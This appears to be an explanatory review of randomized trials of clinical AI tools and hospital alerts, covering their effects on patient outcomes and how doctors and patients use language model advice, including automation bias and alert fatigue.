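Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so researchers estimate treatment effects from randomized trials in one of two ways. In risk modeling, they divide patients into groups by predicted risk and compare treated and untreated patients within each group. In effect modeling, they look directly for characteristics that change how well the treatment works. One popular method, the causal forest, builds thousands of decision trees that split patients into groups with different treatment effects, then combines the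 results.

Effect modeling is more flexible but produces more false positives. Selby and colleagues judged 87% of the differences reported from risk modeling credible, compared with 32% of those from effect modeling. The typical effect model tested 17 characteristics, and researchers checked only 10 of the 41 models on patients outside the original data.

Blood pressure treatment illustrates the difficulty of predicting who will benefit. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a causal forest analysis of SPRINT, a large trial in which intensive treatment reduced cardiovascular disease by 25%. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 lowered risk by 1.65 percentage points, while treating the people predicted to benefit lowered it by 9.36 points. The second figure is hard to believe. If a 25% reduction amounts to 1.65 points, only about 7% of these patients would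 have had an event without intensive treatment, so a reduction of more than 9 points would require a group at much higher risk. Selby and colleagues also found two causal forest analyses of SPRINT and a similar trial that reached opposite conclusions about whether the treatment effect varied at all.

A rule for choosing which patients to treat needs testing, even if it is based on good estimates of treatment effects. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues explain how to do this with an existing trial, by looking only at patients whose random assignment happened to match the rule. Suppose the hospital's 2,000 patients had been in a trial that gave half of each risk group the treatment. Among the 1,000 whose assignment matched a rule of treating only the 10% group, 225 would die. Among the 1,000 whose assignment matched a rule of treating only the 40% group, 250 would die. This difference of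 25 per 1,000 is the same as the 50 lives saved among 2,000 patients.

This calculation assumes that doctors follow the rule. In practice they may modify a recommendation, or a patient may never get the intended treatment, as *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues therefore consider a cluster randomized trial the ultimate test. In such a trial, researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians get the model, then compare outcomes for all their patients. Randomized trials of alerts for kidney injury, fetal distress and abnormal ECGs also compare outcomes with and without the alert, so they can detect harm that measuring accuracy alone would miss.

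*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,266 high-risk patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Some clinics offered extra support first to the patients with the highest predicted risk, and others to those with the highest predicted benefit. Patients in the clinics that ranked by benefit had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than those in the clinics that ranked by risk. The study was not randomized, so this result is much harder to trust than one from a randomized trial.

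Sheth and colleagues didn't randomize the clinics, though, and several of the researchers work for the company that provides the support and earns money when visits fall. The 31% of patients who actually took part had 208 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months, which would account for a reduction of only about 64 across the whole group, compared with the 92 reported. Chance could explain the gap, but so could differences between the clinics unrelated to how they ranked patients.

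## Trials of hospital alerts with deaths and complications as outcomes

Many hospitals use software that checks patients' records, heart traces or scans for signs of danger and warns the staff. Several large randomized trials have compared deaths and complications with and without these warnings. Most of the trials described here found no clear benefit to patients. Three reported that patients did better, but each of those results has weaknesses.

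### Fetal heart traces during labour

During labour, staff can continuously record the baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions on a trace called a cardiotocograph. Some patterns are signs that the baby is short of oxygen, and doctors can respond by speeding up the birth. Because the traces are hard to read, *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) tested software that reads them and shows a blue, yellow or red alert depending on how worrying the pattern is.

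The researchers randomized 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland. Staff could see every woman's trace on a screen but got the alerts for only half of the women. The software made no recommendations, and staff received no extra training in how to respond to an abnormal trace.

The main outcome combined deaths during labour or in the first 28 days, serious disturbances of brain function, and long stays in a neonatal unit by babies who were in poor condition at birth. It occurred in 172 of 23,263 babies with the alerts and 171 of 23,351 without them (risk ratio 1.01, interval 0.82 to 1.25). A reduction of more than about 18% is therefore unlikely. The trial provides little evidence about deaths alone, because only 13 of these 343 babies died. Average development scores were almost the same in the two groups in a sample of children followed to age two.

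The alerts changed care only slightly. Doctors tested the baby's blood during labour for 10.3% of women in the alert group and 9.5% in the other group. Yellow alerts were 13% less frequent than they would have been in the other group, based on running the software on the stored traces. Staff may have reacted to early alerts, for instance by reducing a drug that strengthens contractions, but the researchers had no direct evidence of this. The median time from the last red alert to the birth was 58 minutes in both groups.

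The researchers had assumed that much poor care happens because staff fail to recognize abnormal traces. An expert panel reviewed 71 of the most serious cases and judged that better care might have changed the outcome in 27 of them (38%), with similar shares in the two groups. In most of these 27 cases, staff seemed to have recognized the problem but managed it badly. If staff missed the abnormality in a third of the 27, even perfect alerts could have prevented only 9 of the 71 cases (13%). The trial's results don't rule out a benefit of that size.

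Many red alerts were also false alarms. One of the researchers checked 473 traces and found that the last red alert reflected a real concern about the baby in only 58% of them. In 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's. The software also didn't account for how long the labour had lasted or how it was progressing, so staff had good reasons not to act on an alert alone.

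The same staff cared for women in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at reading traces without them, which would hide some of the software's benefit. Brocklehurst and colleagues had expected the software to be most helpful to clinicians who are naturally poor at recognizing patterns, and these clinicians would be the least likely to learn from it.

### Kidney injury alerts

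Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that usually causes no symptoms but raises the level of creatinine in the blood. About 15% of hospital patients have it, and their records mention it less than half the time. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up alert at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System.

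The software looked for patients whose creatinine had risen by a set amount and randomly assigned 6,030 of them to an alert or usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up with links to relevant tests appeared whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's chart. The alert was almost perfectly accurate because doctors define the condition by this rise in creatinine. Only 11 patients did not have it, and they were included because of laboratory errors.

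| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids ordered by drip within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Kidney injury on the patient's problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The risk ratio for the main outcome, in the second-last row, was 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians noticed the alerts, since they recorded acute kidney injury more often and ordered slightly more tests and fluids. But doctors have no proven way to stop the condition from getting worse, and the alerts didn't identify anything specific to change, such as a drug harming the patient's kidneys.

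The results differed between hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with the alert (15.6%) died within 14 days, compared with 33 of 386 without it (8.6%), a risk ratio of 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72; P = 0.003).

Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the ratio only to 1.58, and the interval still excluded 1. The usual-care group had not been unusually lucky either, since its death rate was the same as these hospitals' rate two years before the trial. In an earlier trial of a similar alert at another hospital, 7.7% of patients died with the alert and 7.1% without it, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

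However, the P value of 0.003 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, so finding a grouping with a striking difference is fairly easy. A test of whether the effect on deaths varied among the six hospitals, which doesn't depend on any grouping, gave a P value of 0.05.

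At the four teaching hospitals, a smaller share of patients died with the alert (7.9%) than without it (9.0%). If the death rates without the alert are what the alert group would otherwise have had, that group had about 27 extra deaths at the non-teaching hospitals and about 27 fewer at the teaching hospitals. The alert could have caused deaths in one kind of hospital and prevented nearly the same number in the other, but chance could produce much the same pattern if the alert had no effect.

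The apparent harm, 7 extra deaths per 100 patients, is also very large for an alert that changed fluid orders for only about 4 in 100 across the trial. The researchers found that none of the factors they checked (fluids, drugs, specialist visits and the number of other alerts) explained the deaths. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted staff from more important problems, or pushed doctors to do something unnecessary for fear of lawsuits.

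Chance probably explains most of the difference, although a smaller real harm is possible. The ethics boards had let the researchers enroll patients without consent because an alert seemed so unlikely to affect them. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption was wrong. Even if the harm was due to chance, the trial gives hospitals no reason to install an alert like this one.

Other studies of kidney alerts have had mixed results. Wilson and colleagues describe a British randomized trial with 24,059 episodes of kidney injury. Patients left hospital sooner, but their risk of death didn't change. In a study of 64,512 patients before and after a hospital system introduced decision support, the death rate fell from 10.2% to 9.4%, but other improvements in care could have contributed.

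### An alert based on heart recordings

The ECG alert trial counted earlier among the positive AI trials took place in Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that uses a patient's ECG to predict the risk of death, in a trial of 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. The software warned physicians when a patient's score was higher than 95% of people's, as it was for about 10% of patients in the hospitals.

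Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) overall and 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) among patients with high-risk ECGs. A real effect should be larger in the high-risk group, because an alert can help only the patients it flags.

Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. This could have saved lives, because close monitoring lets staff respond quickly when a patient gets worse, but the researchers say they do not yet know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths.

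The upper limit of the interval is just below 1, so the overall result is barely significant. If the groups were the same size, about 287 patients died with the alert and 343 without it, and roughly three more deaths in the alert group would have raised the limit above 1. The trial included only 39 physicians, so the result could also depend heavily on how a few of them responded to warnings. Physicians elsewhere might respond differently.

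The result for cardiac deaths is even harder to believe. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% died of heart problems with the alert and 2.4% without it (hazard ratio 0.07, 0.01 to 0.56), or roughly 2 deaths versus 19 in a group of about 800 patients. It would be very surprising if a warning and some extra monitoring prevented more than 90% of cardiac deaths. With so few deaths, much of the difference is probably luck.

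Judgments about the cause of death could also have influenced this figure. Thirteen of the researchers, including all five who reviewed the medical records, may profit from use of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Total deaths don't depend on those judgments. They fell by about 56, and cardiac deaths among flagged patients account for only about 17 of that drop.

The model also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis in the control group, so a high score indicates that a patient is very ill, but not that extra care will help. Some of the flagged patients were probably beyond treatment. A modest reduction in deaths is believable, but the trial needs repeating with more physicians before anyone relies on the size of that reduction.

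### Sepsis screening and ward scores

Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested a much simpler alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. It used qSOFA, a score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the nurses and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it. It also guided them through an assessment and suggested tests and treatments.

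The trial had a stepped-wedge design. All 45 wards began with the alert running silently, and every two months the researchers made it visible on five more wards, in a random order. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the system. But patients with the visible alert are, on average, treated later in the trial, so anything else that changes over time can distort the comparison. This trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the COVID-19 pandemic began a few months after it started.

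| | Visible alert | Silent alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 29,442 | 30,613 |
| Triggered an alert | 14.6% | 17.6% |
| Of these, had fluids ordered within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Of these, had lactate measured within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Of these, started new antibiotics on the ward | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Had COVID-19 on admission | 11.8% | 5.2% |

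The raw death rates were almost identical, but after adjusting for time and for differences between wards, the researchers estimated that the alert reduced deaths by 15% (adjusted relative risk 0.85, 0.77 to 0.93). Critical Care Reviews gives the detailed figures in its summary and warns that the result depends on the adjustment. The model implies that about 3.7% of patients in the visible-alert group would have died without the alert, compared with 3.1% in the other group.

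This could be right, since patients in the later group were more than twice as likely to have COVID-19 and more of them had weakened immune systems. But if they were sicker overall, more of them would probably have triggered the alert, and fewer did. This evidence isn't decisive, because nurses may have recorded vital signs differently once they knew that the readings could set off an alert.

The estimated benefit also seems too large. It amounts to one life saved for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 lives in the whole group. The alert led to fluids within 12 hours for about 330 extra patients and new antibiotics for about 370. That would mean one life saved for every two or three extra patients treated, far more than these treatments could plausibly achieve. Some patients may also have received the same treatment sooner, and *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a summary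 on a healthcare management site, suggests that nurses and doctors may have communicated better after an alert. Even so, the true reduction in deaths is probably smaller than 15%.

After adjustment, patients with the visible alert had higher odds of starting dialysis or a similar treatment (odds ratio 1.20), of a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics (1.30), and of an emergency call for cardiac arrest (1.24). Greater use of antibiotics could explain the increase in infections. The pandemic might explain the increase in dialysis, but if the adjustment didn't remove that effect, it may not have removed the pandemic's effect on deaths either. A small benefit seems more likely than none, but this trial is weaker evidence for it than the narrow interval suggests.

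Studies without randomization have also found fewer deaths with alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined records from 718,000 patients in four groups of English hospitals. Three of the groups introduced a screening tool, and deaths fell afterward in all three, but after adjustment for existing trends the reduction was significant in only two. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (relative risk 0.81, 0.71 to 0.91).

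An older trial of a general warning score had a clearer null result. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes a 2013 report by Bailey and colleagues on 19,116 patients at one American hospital between 2007 and 2011. Patients who triggered the alert were much more likely to need intensive care or die, but sending the alert to a nurse manager didn't change how many of them had either outcome. Results from one hospital in those years are weak evidence about ward scores in general, especially those that summon a doctor directly.

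### Faster reading of stroke scans

Some software finds only what a specialist would find, but sooner. In the most severe kind of stroke caused by a clot, the clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and doctors can remove it with a tube passed through a blood vessel. The procedure works better the earlier they do it.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software that looks for blockages in the large arteries that supply the brain and alerts the stroke team's phones within minutes of the scan. The team could also view the images and message each other in the same app. Four Houston-area hospitals turned on the system one at a time, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. The researchers were reluctant to withhold the software for long because Medicare was already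 paying hospitals extra to use it.

After adjustment for differences between patients, the procedure began 11.2 minutes sooner with the software (interval 4.2 to 18.2). At 90 days, 42% of patients could live independently, compared with 32% before the software, but the adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 had an interval from 0.42 to 4.0. With 243 patients, the trial was far too small to show whether saving 11 minutes reduces disability.

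Deaths fell from 31% (44 of 140 patients) before the switch to the software to 13% (13 of 103) after it, and the researchers have no clear explanation. An 11-minute gain could hardly prevent 18 deaths per 100 patients. The patients treated after the switch had slightly better scans when they arrived, and fewer had a blockage in the main artery supplying the front of the brain (13% against 21%). These differences and chance are more likely explanations than the software.

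*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (2026), a larger study without randomization, analyzed about 970 patients in a stroke registry. At smaller stroke centers, the time from the scan to the start of the procedure fell from 120 to 99 minutes after the hospitals introduced the software. Patients' recovery didn't differ significantly.

### Treatment advice after a stroke

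In a much larger Chinese trial, software that supports doctors' decisions did improve an outcome that matters to patients. Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomized 77 hospitals, which enrolled 21,603 patients within seven days of a stroke. Doctors at 38 hospitals had software that analyzed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended evidence-based treatments. The other 39 hospitals provided usual care.

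Within three months, 2.9% of patients with the software had a new stroke or heart attack or died of a vascular cause, compared with 3.9% of those without it (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.93). After a year, the rates were 4.0% and 5.5%. Serious bleeding, the main danger of drugs that prevent clots, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Disability and deaths from all causes didn't differ significantly either. Most disability after a stroke comes from the first stroke, which had already happened. If the software prevented a new event in 1 patient in 100, it could reduce the share of patients with disability by at most about 1 percentage point. One physician who rated the trial for a McMaster University evidence service found it anomalous that disability was unaffected, but a difference that small would be hard to detect.

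The measured change in care was small. Doctors with the software delivered 91.4% of the recommended care, compared with 89.8% without it. Each patient was eligible for seven or eight recommended steps, so the difference is about 12 extra steps per 100 patients. Preventing one event with every 12 extra steps would be a large effect. The software may also have improved care in ways this measure misses, for example by helping doctors match a drug to the cause of the stroke.

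Staff in the GOLDEN BRIDGE II trial knew which hospitals had the software. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* says the researchers acknowledge that differences between the hospitals, or in care after discharge, might have affected the results. The American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024) summary describes the intervention as multifaceted, so the trial can't show how much the AI analysis of scans contributed beyond the treatment recommendations. The trial still provides the strongest evidence of benefit among these trials, because the researchers randomized many hospitals at once and the result didn't depend on adjusting for a pandemic.

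### Faster reading of chest X-rays

The largest trial of using AI to decide which images radiologists read first found almost no effect on patients' progress. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) describes a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. Radiologists had access to the AI throughout, but on randomly chosen days the software also moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue.

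University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to a radiologist's report on an X-ray was 34 hours with AI prioritization and 47 hours without it. But the median time to a CT scan, the next step, was 53 days in both groups. The 558 people with lung cancer received their diagnosis after a median of 44 days with prioritization and 46 days without it. Cancer stages were similar in the two groups, and treatment started no sooner with prioritization.

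The 13 hours saved were about 1% of a 46-day wait. Even if every X-ray had been reported immediately, the saving would have been only about two days. According to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, the trial left the rest of the care pathway unchanged, and most of the delay came after the report.

An earlier British trial suggests that faster reporting can help if the next step is also fast. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022) found that immediate reporting by radiographers halved the time to a lung cancer diagnosis, probably because patients went quickly to a CT scan. The radiographers were about as accurate as the local radiologists, so the gain came from speed. Earlier diagnosis is a process outcome, though, and doesn't show that more patients survived.

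### Differences between the successes and failures

An alert can improve patients' health only if an effective action exists, staff take it in time, and they would not have done so without the alert. The table compares the trials on these points.

| Software | Effective action | Change in care | Without the software | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal heart alerts | Faster delivery | Slight, with births no sooner after a red alert | Staff recognized most problems | No difference |
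| Kidney alerts | None proven | Slightly more tests and fluids | 63% had the condition on their problem list | No overall difference |
| ECG alerts | Intensive care | More intensive care | Unknown | Fewer deaths |
| Sepsis alerts | Antibiotics and fluids | Twice as many early fluid orders | 72% started new antibiotics | Fewer deaths after adjustment |
| Ward score (2013) | Depends on the illness | Unknown | Unknown | No difference |
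| Stroke scan alerts | Clot removal | Treatment 11 minutes sooner | Doctors found the clot slightly later | No clear difference in disability |
| Stroke treatment advice | Drugs that prevent another stroke | Slightly more recommended care | Doctors gave 90% of recommended care | Fewer new events |
| X-ray prioritization | CT scan and treatment | Reports 13 hours sooner, CT no sooner | Radiologists reported within about two days | Same cancer stage |

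In the three trials where patients did better, an effective treatment existed and staff gave more of it. There was no proven treatment for the kidney alert to prompt, and in the fetal heart and X-ray trials staff took the action that mattered no sooner. Two of the three successful systems, those for sepsis and stroke, also recommended what to do next.

Whether staff would have noticed the problem without an alert is a weaker explanation for the results. Doctors without the stroke system already knew about every stroke and gave most of the recommended care, yet patients did better when their doctors had the system. Clinicians often overlooked kidney injury, but alerting them to it made no difference to outcomes. Accuracy doesn't explain the results either, because the kidney alert was nearly perfect, while the sepsis alert used a crude score that misses many early cases.

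This pattern comes from only eight trials, and explanations are easy to find after seeing the results. The trials differ in many other ways, including the illness, the country and the quality of the evidence. If the estimated benefits of the sepsis and ECG alerts turned out to be mostly chance or bias, only one clear success would remain. A better test would randomize hospitals to the same alert with or without a required response, which none of these trials did.

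## How clinicians and patients use the output

A computer's diagnosis or warning can help a patient only if someone acts on it, and in several of the hospital trials staff did much the same as they would have done without it. Experiments with written cases help explain why. Because the researchers know the right answer to each case, they can tell whether people ignored good advice, accepted bad advice, or gave the system too little information for good advice. These experiments measure the quality of people's answers, not the effect on patients.

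### Good advice ignored

Doctors sometimes order inappropriate scans. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests* describes a trial at three German university hospitals, where half of the 26 participating departments got software that rated how appropriate each request was. AuntMinnie's *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders* reports that the software didn't reduce inappropriate requests. Few doctors changed a request that the software had rated inappropriate, and some of those who did switched to an even less suitable test. Users found the software slow and said it listed too few reasons for ordering a scan, so some of them may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list.

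The best-known experiment on this problem, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4, a large language model (AI that reads and writes text) available through ChatGPT. It randomized 50 US physicians in November and December 2023. Half could use GPT-4 along with their normal resources, and the other half could use anything except a language model. They had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

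The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, its median score was 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may not have known how to prompt the model well. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while 14 of the 50 doctors had used ChatGPT once or never. Doctors may also have settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

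The 92% is also uncertain, because it comes from only three runs on six cases. The interval for GPT-4's lead over doctors without it was 2 to 30 points. The scoring rewarded complete answers, which may have favored a model that fills in every box. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right compared with doctors without it (interval 0.9 to 4.0), so the trial may have missed a useful improvement in the part of the task that matters most to a patient.

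A doctor can gain little from a model that diagnoses more accurately. Suppose, for example, that a doctor diagnoses 750 of 1,000 patients correctly, a model diagnoses 900 correctly, and their errors are independent. The model would then be right and the doctor wrong for 225 patients, with the reverse true for 75.

| What the doctor does when the two disagree | Good advice followed (of 225) | Bad advice followed (of 75) | Correct diagnoses per 1,000 |
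|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the model | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Follows it one time in ten | 23 | 8 | 765 |
| Follows two-thirds of the good advice and a third of the bad | 150 | 25 | 875 |
| Always follows the model | 225 | 75 | 900 |
| Follows only the good advice | 225 | 0 | 975 |

The doctor in the third row judges fairly well when to trust the model, but still does worse than the model would alone. A more accurate model would hardly help a doctor who rarely follows it. If the model's accuracy rose from 90% to 98%, the doctor in the second row would make 773 correct diagnoses instead of 765.

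*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. But the MASAI trial found that radiologists supported by AI detected more breast cancers with no loss of specificity.

### Trials where the result was different

Around the same time as the diagnosis trial, many of the same researchers tested GPT-4 on decisions about patient care, such as how to follow up a lung nodule found by chance on a scan. The trial included 92 physicians and ran from November 2023 to April 2024. Goh, Gallo and colleagues first reported it in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), and Nature Medicine published it in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Doctors with GPT-4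 scored 43.0% and doctors without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. These scores look low because the scoring guides listed every reasonable answer an expert panel could think of.

Doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, unlike in the diagnosis trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that the tasks, the scoring or the way doctors used the model could explain the difference. Doctors may find it easier to accept an extra consideration for a treatment plan than to give up a diagnosis. The graders also didn't deduct points for wrong answers, so doctors could have scored higher by writing more. Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it.

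The 2026 ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for sale in Europe for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomized 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Each physician diagnosed three published cases, one each of Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever. Their first choice was correct in 33.3% of cases with the software and 35.0% without it. They took 94 seconds per case with the software and 206 without it.

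Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports doctors' accuracy before and after they consulted any sources. It rose from 22.2% to 33.3% in the group using the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the group using their usual sources. Without a control group, the 11-point gain would have appeared to come from the software, even though doctors improved about as much with their usual sources.

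| Trial | Tool alone | Doctors with the tool | Doctors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (GPT-4, 2023) | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Goh and colleagues, management (GPT-4, 2023–24) | 43.7% | 43.0% | 35.7% |
| ALLIANCE (Prof. Valmed, reported in 2026) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 35.0% |

Prof. Valmed alone was right only 33.3% of the time, so it gave these doctors little good advice that they could have ignored. With about 120 answers in each group, the trial was also too small to rule out an improvement of up to about 10 points. Saving almost two minutes per case could still be useful in a busy clinic if the quicker answers are as good.

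An earlier trial in the same specialty had a better result with less experienced users. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found that students diagnosed cases more accurately with a language model than with conventional resources, and more accurately than the model did alone. Students took 505 seconds per case with the model, compared with 287 without it. The extra time may partly explain their greater accuracy, if they used it to check the model's suggestions.

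### Bad advice accepted

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

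*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made participants ten times as likely to decide accurately, while wrong advice made them much less accurate than people working unaided. The tenfold figure is probably a change in odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. The review adds that people defer more to a computer when its answer is hard to check. Explaining the answer doesn't reliably prevent this, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

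In ALLIANCE, the software group's average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so they became more overconfident. The control group was also overconfident. The researchers reported signs that doctors relied on the software too much, and few signs that they relied on it too little.

Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. When the researchers compared doctors' notes from visits with and without the chatbot, they couldn't tell them apart better than by chance. They interpret this as evidence that doctors didn't copy the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if its assessments had matched what they would have written anyway.

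A more accurate model gives less bad advice, but it probably also makes people check that advice less carefully. A radiologist who has seen a system give 500 correct answers in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue is the opposite problem. Clinicians who see many unhelpful alerts start to dismiss them without reading them, including the ones that matter.

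Rare conditions make this likely even with a fairly accurate system. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are getting dangerously worse, and an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It will go off for 16 of the 20 and for 98 of the other 980, so about six of every seven alerts will be false. If nurses respond to only half of the alerts, whether true or false, 8 of the 20 patients will get help because of the alert, and the effective sensitivity will be 40%.

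Low response rates don't prove that clinicians are fatigued. In the trial of software that looked for diagnoses missing from patients' records, clinicians accepted only 22% of alerts, but they may have read the others and correctly rejected them. Staff in the fetal heart trial also had reason to discount red alerts, since many were false alarms. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to vary the number of alerts at random and see whether staff who received more were less likely to respond to correct ones, which the hospital alert trials didn't do.

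Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that the sound of polyp detection software disturbed some endoscopists, and that false markings, which appear as boxes on the screen, could be exhausting.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients also have the problem of deciding which symptoms to mention. Bean and colleagues studied this in 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and emergencies and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

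The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read one or two scenarios as if they had the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. Each group gave 600 responses.

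Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was no better or worse than people using the models at choosing the level of care, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that they named one in a little under half of cases.

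Relevant conditions dropped out at two points, as the table shows.

| | Model given the full scenario | Model in conversation with a person | The person's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points on average, happened because the models often received incomplete information or misinterpreted it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message contained only part of the relevant information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully reply.

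The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model recommended emergency care to one and lying down in a dark room to the other.

The second loss, of at least 34 points, happened because people didn't use the right suggestion when they got it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, barely better than picking from the model's list at random.

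The participants weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones are more accurate and may be better at asking follow-up questions. But Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether more medical knowledge would help people who leave out important symptoms. Choosing the right level of care also matters more to a patient's safety than naming the condition, and the models alone chose the wrong level 44% of the time.

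Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with another language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than real people did, and their results for each scenario barely predicted the real ones. Simulated patients may be too good at passing on information. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) made simulated patients more realistic by giving them mistaken beliefs. The accuracy of all six models fell markedly, whereas conversation without such beliefs changed it by no more than 6 percentage points. Patients' mistaken beliefs may therefore reduce accuracy more than the conversation itself does.

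### Loss of skill

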